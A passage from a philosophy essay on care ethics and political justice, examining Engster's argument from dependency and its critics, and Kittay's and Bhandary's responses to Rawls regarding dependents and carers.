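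A better repair would be to ask what the adult thinks now. Suppose someone asks her whether it would have been wrong for everyone around her to let her starve at three weeks old. Almost anybody would say yes. She then accepts that capable people ought to care for a helpless baby, and she will find it hard to explain why this should apply only to her. Her duty would come from a judgment she holds today, not from crying she cannot remember. This version is more convincing, but it would not bind someone who answered no, because it depends on opinions people actually hold. Gewirth's method was meant to avoid relying on such opinions.

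### Is it inconsistent to refuse?

*Why Do We Owe Duties to Care?* (Chadha-Sridhar 2026) makes the most direct attack on the argument. Someone may say that he demands no care from others and so owes them none, or that he will pay for whatever care he needs. Chadha-Sridhar thinks this attitude may well be immoral but is not illogical.

A man who called for help at twenty and refuses to give it at fifty may simply have changed his mind. He contradicts himself only if he believes both that people owe help to those in need and that he owes them none. Engster expects him to need care again one day and to appeal to the same principle when he does. But the man could want help then without believing that anyone owes it to him. He might say that other people would be free to abandon him, and a few tough-minded people would mean it. Most who said so would not, and it is fair to call them hypocrites,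 but that charge does not apply to someone who is openly selfish.

Engster's argument gives a better answer to the man who pays for his care. He did not pay for the care he received as a baby, and his money can buy a nurse now only because other people raised her and looked after her when she was ill. He has therefore benefited from a great deal of care he never paid for. This is a better reason to call him unfair than inconsistent, because benefiting from care does not show that he claimed it as something owed to him.

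### Gheaus's objection: parents, gifts and purchases

Anca Gheaus (2010), reviewing *The Heart of Justice*, describes another way to resist the argument. On this view, parents owe their children care because they are responsible for the children's existence. Children did not choose to exist, so receiving this care puts them under no obligation. Adults receive care as a gift or in exchange for money or services. Nothing in a person's history therefore creates a duty to look after strangers, and adults have to make their own arrangements for the care they may need. Gheaus does not recommend this position, but thinks Engster's argument is vulnerable to it.

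Engster can partly avoid the objection that receiving care creates no debt, because he derives the duty from having claimed care, whether or not anyone provided it. A neglected child therefore grows up with the same duty as one who was well cared for. This may sound harsh, but someone whose own calls for help went unanswered has good reason to think that people should answer such calls.

The objection is stronger if it concerns the principle that a baby's claim implies. By crying, a baby may commit itself at most to the view that parents should care for their children. Engster had already considered such narrower appeals in 2006, granting that people often ask for help in the name of family or friendship. But he thinks these appeals always rest on the general principle, because any capable person could meet the need.

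The case of orphans supports this reply. Someone who holds that only parents owe care must accept that, if her own parents had died, everyone else could rightly have left her to die too, and few people would accept that. But the example supports a more limited duty than Engster's, one that requires strangers to step in only when the people chiefly responsible are missing or fail.

Gheaus thinks the most direct answer to the objection would be that people should receive care simply because they need it, even if they have been irresponsible. She adds that it would then be hard to justify giving some people less care than others, whereas Engster seems to require only that everyone has enough. If need is a sufficient reason for care, Engster also does not have to show that the carer once claimed care.

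### Fairness in place of consistency

Chadha-Sridhar tries to rescue Engster's argument by restating it as one about fairness. The principle of fairness requires people who voluntarily benefit from a cooperative scheme to contribute their share to it. Baier had already described caring as such a scheme. Everyone draws on it, so everyone should help to keep it going, and a person who only takes from it is a free rider.

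Chadha-Sridhar also rejects this version, for three reasons. First, many people never accepted the benefits voluntarily. Some received care only as small children, and others lack the mental capacity to accept anything. Second, those who did accept care may believe they have already paid for it, or that they owe nothing because there was no care when they needed it. Third, the account gives strange results about how much people owe. A healthy person who has rarely seen a doctor would owe less care than someone who has often been ill, although the healthy person is probably better able to provide it.

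The point about voluntary acceptance is less decisive than it looks, because philosophers disagree about whether fairness requires it. George Klosko has argued that people can owe a share towards goods that nobody can do without, such as national defence, even if they never chose to receive them. Care in infancy is at least as necessary as national defence. The point about how much people owe is harder to answer, because it is natural to think that those who take more out of a scheme should put more in.

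Neither objection weakens Engster's original version much. He does not say that people choose to depend on others, and a single claim to care is enough to commit a person to the principle, so how often someone has been ill doesn't matter. Chadha-Sridhar nevertheless classes him as a "voluntarist", someone who traces the duty to past voluntary acts, arguing that his appeal to consistency works only with the help of fairness. Engster could reject that label, but he would still have to answer the objection that refusing to care is selfish without being contradictory.

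### Goodin, and Engster's turn to vulnerability

Other philosophers have tried to explain the duty without asking what the carer did in the past. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that people have special duties to their families and friends because they are vulnerable to one another, rather than because they took those duties on, as they would under a contract. *Vulnerability Ethics Abortion and Organ Donation* gives the example of a husband's duty to be faithful. On the contract view, he has this duty because he promised, while on Goodin's view he has it because his wife is uniquely vulnerable to what he does.

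Goodin's view fits many cases well. Nobody agrees to have parents who grow old, yet most people think they owe their old parents something. The view also extends to strangers, since they too can be vulnerable to what a person does.

Kittay and the philosopher Grace Clement used Goodin's model to explain why people must care for one another. As Chadha-Sridhar reports, Engster objected in 2005 that Goodin assumes we should care about other people's vulnerability without giving a reason, though Engster acknowledged that Goodin had not set out to provide one. Chadha-Sridhar agrees with the criticism and links it to David Hume's point that a fact alone does not establish what anyone ought to do. I can't conclude from the fact that I could hurt someone that I shouldn't, unless I already accept that hurting people is wrong.

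Engster later argued, in *Care Ethics, Dependency, and Vulnerability* (2019), that care ethics should be built around vulnerability instead of dependency, because this would let it address more issues and clear up ambiguities in the theory. He kept his argument from consistency but started it from vulnerability, and he did not adopt Goodin's way of deriving the duty to care.

Vulnerability might appeal to Engster as a new starting point because it is permanent, whereas many adults go decades without being dependent. A man who says he depends on nobody cannot deny that a car could hit him this afternoon. The revised argument can therefore appeal to his situation today and does not have to rely on his dependence as an infant.

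The change also makes it harder to say who owes what to whom. Dependency picks out people who cannot manage alone, whereas almost everybody is vulnerable to many others. Chadha-Sridhar gives the example of a farmer abroad whom shoppers may harm by what they buy. Nor does the change answer Chadha-Sridhar's objection to both versions, that a person can refuse to care without being inconsistent. Someone can know that he is vulnerable, hope for help and still deny that he owes any.

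### Collins's dependency principle

Collins (2015), in *The Core of Care Ethics*, tries to unite care ethics under the slogan that dependency relationships generate responsibilities. Her dependency principle holds that people have a strong duty to help with someone's important interest if they are capable enough and the burden is not too great. It resembles the familiar principle that a passer-by who can easily rescue a drowning child must do so. Collins uses "dependency" more broadly than Engster does in his early work. On her account, a person may depend on whoever is well placed to help, even if that person can meet her own basic needs.

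Collins avoids many of Engster's difficulties. Her principle applies to people who have never asked for anything and to those who pay their own way, and it does not depend on what a baby means by crying. Groups can have the duty as well as individuals. But anyone who doubts that strangers owe one another help will also doubt her principle, and Engster set out to answer that doubt.

In his review of *The Core of Care Ethics*, Engster objects that Collins asks too much. He imagines a neighbour's child asking him for a lift to church one morning because her mother has to work. His car is working, and he had planned only to watch sport on television. Collins counts taking a child to church as a possible example of care, so her principle seems to make the lift a duty. By the same reasoning, he might have to help his neighbours climb mountains, build model aeroplanes and prune their roses, if these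 things mattered enough to them. Collins answers the general worry about demandingness by saying that mature care steers between selfishness and selflessness. Engster thinks she needs a narrower idea of the interests that care serves.

The example shows an advantage of Engster's own theory, which defines care much more narrowly and so does not imply that anyone owes anyone else a well-kept rose bed. But his definition may also exclude some things that most people regard as care. Gheaus mentions listening to a friend who is upset.

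### A duty that relationships activate

Chadha-Sridhar thinks that Goodin and Collins each have half of the answer. A relationship does not create a duty by itself, but a general duty to help does not explain why a parent must look after this child in particular. Chadha-Sridhar proposes "hybrid non-voluntarism", which combines the two views.

The argument begins with a natural duty, which people have simply because they are moral agents. Chadha-Sridhar illustrates it with a passer-by who throws a loaf of bread into a bin instead of giving it to a starving child who asks for food. Nearly everyone would blame the passer-by, even though the child is not about to die. The duty covers needs that will lead to significant harm if nobody meets them, and it applies only when the burden on the helper is reasonable. For example, a carer whose employers can no longer pay her does not have to stay on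 without wages.

This duty is dormant until a relationship of dependence activates it. Chadha-Sridhar takes the idea from the philosopher David Enoch, who gives the example of a grocer raising the price of milk. Customers already had a reason to buy less if the price went up, and the increase activates that reason rather than creating an entirely new one. In the same way, a passer-by already had a duty to help, and coming across a bleeding stranger activates it.

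Social rules can also activate the duty, and societies need such rules when several people could help. If three neighbours could each feed a hungry child, each might assume that another will do it. Law and custom normally prevent this by making parents responsible for their own children. This is also why the richest person in the country does not have to feed everybody's children. Someone who moves in with a disabled partner similarly becomes responsible for daily care that the neighbours do not owe, although the neighbours may still have to contribute to public welfare.

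This account explains particular duties better than Engster's principle does, since his principle places a duty on every capable person and leaves open which of them should act. But this account has trouble with the hungry child when no rule assigns responsibility. Chadha-Sridhar holds that the general duty becomes specific only once someone has settled who should help. That seems to excuse all three neighbours while blaming the passer-by with the loaf. The natural answer is that the neighbours have a duty to decide at once who will help, but the account would have to explain where that duty comes from.

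The account also offers no way to persuade someone who denies owing anything to strangers, which Engster hoped to do. It relies on our readiness to blame the passer-by, so a person who does not share that reaction can reject the account without contradicting themselves. Many readers will think this acceptable, since Engster's argument also seems unable to show that such a person's views are inconsistent.

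Chadha-Sridhar adds that if a society's rules require women to care for men but not men for women, the resulting relationships do not activate a moral duty, because the division of work is too unjust. This restriction is sensible, but it means that a duty to care can depend on whether the arrangement behind it is fair. Engster's principle doesn't provide a test of fairness. It requires capable people to help when they can, so it would be satisfied even if the same people did all the helping.

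## Engster: what the minimal theory requires

The principle of consistent dependency requires capable people to help those in need, but it doesn't specify how much help is enough or who should arrange it when several people could. Engster takes up both questions in *The Heart of Justice*, where he builds a political theory on a narrow definition of caring. He calls the theory minimal because it sets out what any acceptable account of justice must include and leaves other values open.

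### What counts as caring

*The Heart of Justice* defines caring as "everything we do directly to help individuals" meet their vital biological needs, develop or maintain their basic capabilities, or avoid or relieve unnecessary or unwanted suffering, so that they can survive, develop and function in society.

In his 2006 article, Engster lists the biological needs as food, clean water, clothing, shelter, rest, a clean environment, basic medical care and protection from harm. He lists the basic capabilities as sensation, emotion, mobility, speech, reason, imagination, affiliation with other people, literacy and numeracy. The clause about suffering covers cases that these lists miss. A nurse who gives morphine to a dying man is caring for him, even though she is neither keeping him alive nor developing his abilities.

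Gheaus points out that under Engster's definition, feeding an infant and teaching children basic maths count as caring, while plumbing and playing music do not. A musician does not meet a vital need, and a plumber meets one only indirectly. For Tronto and Fisher, plumbing is care, because it maintains the world people live in. Engster's word "directly" is hard to apply in some cases. A cook in a hospital basement, for example, feeds patients she never meets, and it is not clear whether she is more like a nurse or a plumber. The narrow definition is still practical, because if people owe one another care and governments must guarantee it, counting every useful job as care would require governments to guarantee almost everything.

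### When people owe care, and to whom first

Engster thinks all caring is admirable, but that people owe it only to those who cannot meet their needs themselves. A woman who cooks for her healthy husband is caring for him, but he would have a right to her cooking only if he could not cook for himself, for example because he had broken both arms.

The limits on the duty imply a rough order of priority. Since nobody has to risk serious harm to themselves or neglect people who already depend on them, a mother may feed her own children before a stranger's and need not ruin her health for either. But these priorities protect only needs, not everything people would like to do for themselves and their families. A family saving for a second holiday cannot claim that feeding a hungry neighbour would endanger it. Taken strictly, the principle requires a lot from comfortable people, although Engster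 wants to avoid an over-demanding theory.

However generous people are, private care will miss someone, because some people have no relatives and others have relatives who are too poor or tired to help. Engster therefore holds that governments must organise care so that it reaches everyone who needs it, while individuals go on caring directly where they can. In 2004 Engster compared the state to a doula, who looks after a new mother while the mother looks after her baby. The state should mainly help people care for themselves and one another, and act as "a caregiver of last resort".

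Noddings had warned that institutions cannot care, and a critic might add that they discourage people from caring. Engster suggests instead that people may show little care for others partly because no institutions encourage and coordinate it. Someone who expects to take paid leave one day to look after a sick parent will expect other people to do the same. He admits that this is speculation.

### The rights of 2004

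Engster set out the content of the theory in 2004 as three groups of rights:

1. *Development and dependency work.* New parents have a right to leave from work and a subsidy. In a child's first years they also receive childcare subsidies, which they may keep as pay for their own caring or spend on daycare. Children have a right to free full-day preschool and then to an education that develops the full range of their capabilities. People who look after someone old, sick or disabled also get leave and subsidies, and anyone who would otherwise have no carer has a right to a place in a group home.
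2. *Civil and economic rights.* These include freedom of speech, assembly and religion, and protection against arbitrary arrest, cruel punishment and discrimination. They also include basic provision for health insurance, housing, heating and food.
3. *Political participation.* All adults have an equal right to take part in politics, partly so that they can tell others about needs that nobody has yet recognised.

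Engster includes civil liberties in his theory of care because they protect people's bodies and give people room to pursue what is good as they see it. He also sets two conditions on how governments provide food, housing and other support. The people who use a programme should help to design and run it, and the officials in charge need enough discretion to respond to individual needs.

These rights limit what a democracy may decide. Voters and legislators may choose how long parental leave lasts or how large a subsidy is, but not whether parents and carers get support at all. Engster accepts that no society can spend without limit. Following Nussbaum, he thinks a society should bring everyone up to a threshold level of the basic capabilities as far as it can, and regard it as a tragedy when anyone falls short.

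Engster bases the list of rights on what people "almost always say they desire", not on a theory of human dignity. That is a reasonable way to draw up a list for a whole society, but it helps less with a particular person who cannot speak or who refuses what he needs. Engster (2026) says more about such cases in *Does Care Need Completing?*, where he responds to Kittay's argument that care is good only if its recipient endorses it, at least implicitly. He replies that this test neither reliably separates good care from bad nor protects people well against paternalism. He prefers an objective standard, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care, and adds that good carers must be attentive, responsive and respectful. An objective standard makes it easier to justify giving insulin to a confused man who pushes the needle away. It also gives more power to whoever applies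 it, so recipients' right to help run their own programmes becomes more important.

### An economy that leaves room for care

*The Heart of Justice* applies the theory to the economy. Engster observes that people work largely so that they can look after themselves and their dependents. He concludes that an economy should above all enable everyone to give care. As Gheaus reports, he gives a caring government four economic goals:

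1. The economy should produce enough for everyone to meet their biological and developmental needs.
2. Distribution should be fair enough for resources actually to go to those needs.
3. All capable citizens should contribute to the shared goals of caring.
4. Government should support care services and make room for personal caring.

Engster's theory implies that everyone should have access to a job that pays enough to support them and their dependents, and that jobs should not systematically prevent workers from caring or put them in unreasonable danger. Governments should also make sure that there are enough caring services, and provide them to people who cannot work.

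If people can live and bring up children decently on 20,000, Engster's theory, unlike Rawls's, gives no reason to prefer an economy in which the poorest group has 30,000. An economy in which everyone has 10,000 would be unacceptable under Engster's theory, despite its equality, if that left people without food or medicine. The theory also gives grounds to criticize a job that pays 150,000 but keeps a father at work every evening until his children are asleep.

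### The case for the welfare state

In *Justice, Care, and the Welfare State* (2015), Engster asks what Western countries should do now. This is a question in non-ideal theory, which starts with the people, budgets and institutions a country already has and looks for reforms it could afford, whereas ideal theory describes a fully just society. He argues that many of the problems people face in post-industrial societies are problems of care, and he applies his theory to children, health care, the elderly, disabled people and the poor.

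Engster's argument about health care shows what the theory can add. He thinks the strongest case for universal health care lies in what doctors and nurses do for patients every day, which is to relieve pain, treat chronic conditions and help people live as well as is reasonably possible. The argument that public medicine makes people healthier is weaker, because health also depends on social conditions and the environment, and a government that only wanted a healthier population might do better to spend the money elsewhere. Maggie FitzGerald Murphy, who reviewed the book, finds this chapter particularly insightful, because home support and rehabilitation are hard to measure and governments often underfund them.

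FitzGerald Murphy is less satisfied with the book's simplifications. The book leaves out racial and ethnic differences, and it assumes that North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand are similar enough for the same policies to suit them all. She also finds Engster's use of the word "justice" jarring. He treats it as a "shell concept" that different theorists can fill with different values.

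This usage separates him from Held, for whom justice has its own content. For Engster, justice has only the content that a theory gives it, and the content he gives it is largely care. Justice and care then fit together easily, but the theory does not account for some complaints of unfairness. For example, a daughter may nurse her father without help from her brothers. If the work ruins her health or keeps her from having a career, Engster can object, because he wants to protect carers' own capabilities. If she has good health, a decent income and some time to herself, everyone in the family has enough care. She may still think her brothers are treating her unfairly, but the minimal theory gives her little support.

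### Enough care or equal care?

The theory requires that everyone have enough care, not that everyone have the same amount. Philosophers call this view sufficiency. Engster doesn't defend it at length, but Gheaus thinks his book implies it. In the book, Engster takes no position on whether wealth should be equal or whether government should be democratic.

That neutrality goes further than the 2004 article, which included an equal right to political participation. But the article already shows why Engster did not want to base a theory of care on democracy. He criticised Tronto for assuming that liberal democracy would become caring if its citizens cared more, and noted that majorities can oppress minorities. Neutrality also has a political advantage, because people who disagree about equality can support the same childcare subsidy. Gheaus suspects that this wide appeal is one of the book's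 main aims.

Gheaus argues that Engster's own premises should lead him to support equal care, because if people's claims to care rest on need alone, there seems to be no reason for some to receive less than others.

The conclusion doesn't follow so directly. A claim based on need ends when someone has met the need. If two patients have both recovered, the one who saw the nurse less often has no complaint. Justice also can't require equal amounts of care, since a severely disabled girl may need care day and night while her brother needs very little. Gheaus has a stronger case when care is scarce. Two people with the same need then have the same claim, and it would be wrong to let one of them wait longer because her family is less persistent. Sufficiency does not settle whether an official should help many people just below the threshold or a few far below it.

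Equality also matters more if care includes love. Cantillon and Lynch (2017), in *Affective Equality, Love Matters*, call being deprived of love a major injustice. They hold that equality in relationships belongs in a theory of justice alongside equal resources, equal respect and equal political voice. They also point out that nobody can pay someone else to do the work of love. A man who hired a substitute to have dinner with his friend would not be maintaining the friendship.

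Governments cannot distribute love equally, but they can influence how much time people have for one another. Cantillon and Lynch cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser's proposal for a society in which employers design every job for someone who also has caring to do, with a shorter working week. This comes close to Engster's principle that jobs should not prevent people from caring. But Cantillon and Lynch also want men and women to share care work equally, which adequate time off for everyone would not guarantee.

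### Are emotional needs part of care?

Gheaus also objects that Engster leaves out emotional needs. Comforting a distressed friend meets none of the biological needs he lists. Engster's list of basic capabilities includes emotion and affiliation, but Gheaus answers that people can keep these abilities while many of their emotional needs go unmet.

The distressed friend's case fits most obviously under the clause about suffering, and Gheaus thinks this leads to a dilemma. If suffering means only the severe kind that comes from unmet biological needs, the clause adds almost nothing to the definition. If it includes every kind of unhappiness, people owe one another far more than Engster intends.

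Engster could base a position between these extremes on the last words of his definition, that care helps people to "survive, develop and function in society". Relieving grief that keeps a man from eating or going to work would then count as care, but relieving disappointment over a lost football match would not. His theory can also require affection for children, if Held is right that they need it to develop normally. This covers most of the serious cases, although comforting a mildly unhappy friend would still not count as care.

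The minimal theory does not cover what Gheaus calls symbolic needs, such as the need for recognition and fair treatment. A state could feed, house and educate a despised minority adequately and still humiliate its members every time they entered a public office. Engster cannot easily dismiss the need for recognition, because in 2004 he used Benjamin's and Honneth's work on it to show that society depends on care. If people need recognition as equals, a government that cares for them cannot be neutral about equality. It would have to treat them as equals in some respects, which might well include giving them a vote.

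### A shared core or a rival theory?

The most serious objection comes from Gheaus, who thinks Engster has to choose between two accounts of his theory. Sometimes Engster says that care belongs at the heart of any theory of justice, because people cannot realise freedom, equality or democracy without the care that keeps them alive. On this reading, egalitarians and liberals can accept the theory and add their own values to it. At other times, Gheaus notes, he presents it as an alternative to egalitarian, libertarian and communitarian theories. If the theory demands less, more people can accept it, but it is less able to replace what they already believe. The publisher's description of *The Heart of Justice* also makes both claims, offering "a new framework of political justice" and then calling the commitments of care theory central to any adequate theory of justice.

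However, a libertarian who thinks that taxing people to help strangers violates their rights cannot accept even the minimal core of Engster's theory. The libertarian may agree that everyone needs care but say that families, charities and markets should supply it. So although every other value depends on care, a public guarantee of care is part of only those theories of justice that already give governments some responsibility for welfare.

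Even among these, agreement ends when someone has to decide what comes first. Rawls gives the basic liberties priority over economic benefits. Suppose a government could fund home care for every frail old person only by conscripting young people as carers for two years. A follower of Rawls might refuse in order to protect the conscripts' liberty. If Engster says that the care must come first, his theory is a rival to Rawls's, but if he says that each society may choose, the care is no longer guaranteed. In his 2004 list, Engster includes both liberties and care and says that no legislature may ignore either, but he doesn't say which should give way.

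Engster has since changed his position on both points. In a later paper, *Care and Justice*, he holds that care ethics can support a comprehensive theory of justice that applies to every area of social life. Such a theory sounds more like a rival than a shared core. But he adds that it is not necessarily the best guide when the parties are in stark conflict. This concession is sensible and brings him closer to Held, who also leaves certain questions to other ways of reasoning. However, people turn to theories of justice largely to settle stark conflicts, such as disputes over conscription and scarce hospital beds.

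### Dependence that people create

In *The Problem with "Caring" Human Rights* (2017), Kari Greenswag examines Engster's attempt to extend his theory to international politics as a set of human rights. She is sympathetic to his goals and to some of his policies, but argues that he accepts existing relations of dependence uncritically. Institutions, social norms and markets, both local and global, shape who depends on whom. A theory that starts from dependence as a fact of life can make these arrangements look natural.

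The case of migrant carers shows the risk. Suppose a rich country recruits nurses from a poor one, and they leave their children with grandparents and send money home. If the patients, the nurses and the children all have adequate care, the arrangement meets Engster's standard. A critic would ask why the rich country does not train its own nurses, and why the best jobs for people from the poor country are abroad.

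Greenswag also calls Engster's human rights only "minimally feminist", because he does not treat women's full and equal political participation as necessary for ending the exploitation of women and their caring work. The 2004 list would partly answer this charge, since it guarantees equal participation to all adults, but Engster's later neutrality about democracy weakens the answer. Held, who insists that care ethics must be feminist, would also refuse to set aside the position of women to win wider agreement.

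Engster has some grounds for criticising dependence that people create. In explaining why owners must look after their pets, he says that people should not make other creatures dependent on them unless they are prepared to care for them. The same principle could apply between people. A company that buys up a valley's only water supply would then owe water to the farmers who live there. But it could meet this obligation by delivering water every day for as long as it liked. Greenswag asks whether the company should control the water at all, and to answer that Engster would need a view about power as well as need.

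## Kittay: what Rawls's theory leaves out

Whereas Engster builds a theory of justice from the duty to care, Eva Feder Kittay starts from Rawls's theory and asks how it treats people who need care and the people who look after them. Her argument, which she calls the dependency critique, appears in *Love's Labor*, first published in 1999.

Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe intellectual and developmental disabilities and will never outgrow her need for care. Nussbaum, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, describes a young woman who loves music and returns affection but will never talk or read. In another era, Nussbaum adds, Sesha would probably have died in infancy or lived in an institution that gave her minimal care. She grew up with parents who could afford a lot of help. Most of the helpers are women, and Kittay is uneasy that they don't get the pay or respect they deserve.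 Kittay calls anyone who looks after a dependent person, paid or unpaid, a dependency worker, which includes both Sesha's parents and the helpers.

Edenberg (2023) explains in *Dependency Care in a Politically Liberal Society* that Kittay offers her critique as a "criterion of adequacy" for any political theory that claims to be egalitarian. Kittay thinks Rawls's theory fails it because he pictures society as an association of free and independent equals. She makes her case by examining his assumptions, and some of her objections are much stronger than others.

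### The circumstances of justice

Rawls took from David Hume the idea that questions of justice arise only under certain conditions, the "circumstances of justice." Bowen (2010) describes these conditions in *Dependency Work, Compensation and Gender Equity*. Resources are moderately scarce, so people gain by cooperating but can't all have everything they want. People are similar enough in physical and mental ability that nobody can dominate the rest, and others can block anyone's plans by uniting. Each person pursues their own idea of a good life.

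Kittay objects that this list omits dependency, which is as much a fact about every society as scarcity. Dependency also shapes what people want, since many of them organise their lives around someone who needs them. In an earlier article, Kittay (1995) wrote that no culture that lasts beyond one generation can escape the claims of dependency. Including scarcity in the list does not cover dependency, because a society with more than enough food and money would still have to decide who stays at home with a sick child.

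Rawls has two replies. The people in the original position know general facts about human societies, so they know that babies need care. He also suggests thinking of these people as "heads of families" who care about at least some members of the next generation. One of Sesha's parents would then represent her interests in the original position.

The head of a family may want things that are bad for others in it. A father may sincerely want the best for his disabled daughter and think his wife should therefore give up her job. Nobody in the original position then represents the wife, and nobody represents a disabled woman whose parents have died or rejected her. So the objection holds for both the dependent person and the dependency worker.

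The assumption of rough equality is a more serious problem. Sesha could never threaten anyone's plans, so if justice applies only among people who could, nobody owes her justice. It would also be strange if natural talents determined whether the principles covered a person at all, since Rawls thinks talents are morally arbitrary and shouldn't by themselves determine what people get.

### Cooperating over a complete life

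Rawls describes citizens as fully cooperating members of society over a complete life. Kittay distinguishes a strong and a weak interpretation of this. On the strong interpretation, citizens cooperate fully at every stage of their lives. Nobody does this, because everyone was once a baby. On the weak interpretation, citizens cooperate over their lives as a whole, with gaps for childhood, illness and old age.

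On the weak interpretation, Rawls has a good answer for most people. If dependency is a stage of every life, people in the original position can plan for it. A forty-year-old woman who pays taxes for nurseries and home nursing is funding the kind of care she once received and will probably need again. Kittay's own remark, in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, that people without disabilities are only "temporarily abled" gives her a reason to vote for those taxes.

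Sesha, however, is not a cooperating member of society at any stage of her life, and Rawls postponed cases like hers. In a passage quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Kittay's critique of Rawls*, he calls it obvious that we have a duty towards all human beings, however severe their disabilities. He says philosophers must at some point see whether his theory can guide them in these cases and, if it cannot, whether they must reject it.

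Rawls is candid about this simplification, and simplifying a hard problem is often sensible. A physicist may ignore friction at first and add it later, but this works only if adding it doesn't change the basic equations. In Rawls's theory, people who know they will not turn out to be Sesha choose the principles before her case is considered, so she can have only what those principles leave over.

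The weak interpretation also leaves open who does the caring. If every citizen got excellent care in infancy and old age from women who gave up their careers and ended up poor, a person planning only for her own dependency would have no complaint. Rawls recognised part of this problem in later work, where he called reproductive labour "socially necessary" and said that a society should either equalise women's share of raising children or compensate them for it. He mentions a common proposal to give a wife who brings up the children an equal share in her husband's income. That would protect a woman whose husband earns well, but not a single mother, a son nursing his father or the women who are paid to look after Sesha.

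### Whose claims does a carer make?

Rawls says that citizens are free partly because they are "self-originating" (later "self-authenticating") sources of valid claims. He means that a citizen's claims carry weight because she makes them, whether or not they serve society or anyone above her. A slave's claims do not count in this way, which is part of what it means to be a slave.

Kittay asks whether a dependency worker fits this description. When one of Sesha's helpers demands better medical treatment for her, the claim starts from Sesha's need, not from the helper's own plans. The helper may also find it hard to press claims for herself. For example, she can't simply go home at the end of her shift if the next person hasn't arrived. Kittay says such a worker has a "transparent self", meaning that when she looks for her own needs, she sees the other person's first.

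Kittay therefore proposes a different basis for equality. As Edenberg describes it, people can claim to be equals because each is "some mother's child", and their claims arise from relations of care they have had or are likely to have. Sesha can claim equality on this basis as fully as anyone else.

The American philosopher Asha Bhandary, who has done most to answer Kittay from within Rawls's theory, thinks a theory of justice should keep treating people as individuals, because the interests of a mother and her child can conflict. Kittay's daughter Sesha might be happiest if her mother never left the house, and a theory that treats the two as a unit cannot count what the mother would lose. Bhandary would rather treat both as sources of claims in their own right, so that nobody can assume that a woman who loves her daughter has no needs of her own.

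I think Bhandary's argument is stronger. A claim can be a person's own even when she makes it for someone else, and Rawls's phrase doesn't require claims to be selfish. Kittay is right that carers often lose sight of their own needs, but that is a reason to insist that they have claims of their own.

Kittay's emphasis on relationships also creates a problem for Sesha. *Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) objects to Kittay's "nested obligations", in which the carer looks after the dependent person and society supports the carer. On this view, the care relationship comes before politics, and the disabled person's claim on society goes through the carer. The article proposes starting with the disabled person's own membership of the political community. Kittay could hardly dismiss this objection, because it resembles the one against Rawls's heads of families.

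### The moral powers and the list of goods

Rawls treats citizens as equals because they have the two moral powers, which are a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Kittay's daughter Sesha may lack both, at least as Rawls describes them. Kittay also objects that Rawls leaves care off his list of primary goods.

This omission can hide the disadvantage carers face. Suppose two women earn the same salary and have the same legal rights and opportunities. One has her evenings free, while the other goes home to an adult daughter whom she must feed, wash and put to bed. They have the same share of the primary goods on Rawls's list, so the difference principle, which favours the least advantaged, would treat them alike. Yet the second woman has far less chance to do anything else she values.

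This is Kittay's strongest objection, because it relies on Rawls's own idea of a primary good. People want primary goods whatever else they want, and nobody forms a plan of life without first receiving years of care. Rawls came close to conceding this. Wolf (2023), in *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*, points to a passage in *Political Liberalism* (1993) in which Rawls says that a principle requiring society to meet basic needs might come before even the equal liberties. But he specifies that the principle covers needs at least insofar as meeting them enables citizens to understand and use their rights. That gives a baby a strong claim to care, because she will grow into a citizen who votes and speaks. It does much less for Sesha, who may never do either, however well people look after her.

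Kittay would add care to Rawls's list of primary goods and recognize a third moral power, the capacity to respond to vulnerability with care. The new power makes caring part of what it is to be a citizen, which helps dependency workers but does not clearly help the people they look after. Kittay's daughter Sesha returns affection, but some people with profound disabilities cannot respond to anyone else's needs. Bhandary argued in *Dependency in Justice* (2010) that Rawls's theory could absorb some of Kittay's revisions in modified form, but that the rest were incompatible with it and would not extend it to "utter dependents" anyway. That seems right about the third power, because whatever ability a theory makes the test of equal standing, some people will lack it.

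### Cooperation as reciprocity

For Rawls, fair cooperation is reciprocal, so everyone who does their part benefits. Sesha receives far more help than she can repay. If justice depends on reciprocity between her and her carers, she has no claim to care and they have no claim to anything in return. Kittay concludes, in a passage quoted in Patheos' *For Mother's Day*, that dependents will remain disenfranchised and that their carers will "share varying degrees of the dependent's disenfranchisement".

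Bowen explains how this happens. A mother spends most of her time and money on a disabled child and has little left for herself, so she depends on her partner, who depends on an employer. The partner may be abusive, or may not earn enough for all of them. The mother is as capable of cooperating as anybody else, but caring for her child has made her dependent.

The objection defeats reciprocity as an exchange between two people. But reciprocity can also be a rule that everyone in a society who can contribute must do so. Sesha does not break that rule, because she is unable to contribute, but a healthy man who leaves all the caring to his sisters does. This kind of reciprocity helps carers because it gives them a complaint against people who could share the work. Kittay also wants to widen reciprocity rather than abandon it. Under her principle of doulia, society owes carers support. Even the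 wider rule, though, only excuses Sesha from contributing and does not establish that anyone owes her care.

### Bhandary's liberal dependency care

Bhandary set out her own theory, which she calls liberal dependency care, in *Freedom to Care* (2020). She keeps the original position and leaves the people in it self-interested, but they now know that everyone needs care at some time, that someone has to provide it, and how a society divides up the work.

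Bhandary gives them this last piece of information with a device she calls the arrow of care map. As Edenberg describes it, the map shows how much care each individual gives and receives. Theorists then look for patterns, such as whether most of the care comes from women or from a racial minority, before they ask whether the arrangement is just. In *The theory of liberal dependency care*, Bhandary gives the example of a Filipino man who looks after an elderly white woman with Alzheimer's disease. The map would lead theorists to ask whether his own mother is going without care.

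Bhandary argues that people with this information would accept four principles:

1. Everyone should receive the care they need to survive.
2. Carers should not be worse off because they are carers.
3. Caring should not fall to social groups that are already disadvantaged.
4. A small part of the population should not do most of the caring, even if its members have nothing else in common.

These principles meet most of Kittay's complaints about dependency workers. A society that paid Sesha's helpers badly would violate the second principle, and also the third if most of them belonged to a disadvantaged group. The daughter whose brothers leave her to nurse their father gets more help here than from Engster's minimal theory. Even if she is healthy and has enough money, the map shows that she is doing the work and her brothers are not. Edenberg rightly calls this part of the theory a compelling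 response to Kittay, because someone who might turn out to be a carer has a selfish reason to want fair terms for carers, once she knows how much caring there is to do.

### Objections from Edenberg and Engster

Edenberg is more critical of what Bhandary adds. Philosophers' views about justice depend on their own experience, and most of those who ignored care had someone else to do it for them. Bhandary therefore wants schools to teach caring skills and autonomy skills, such as observing critically, knowing one's own values and voicing dissent. Carers could then say what is wrong with their situation, and boys would learn to notice what other people need.

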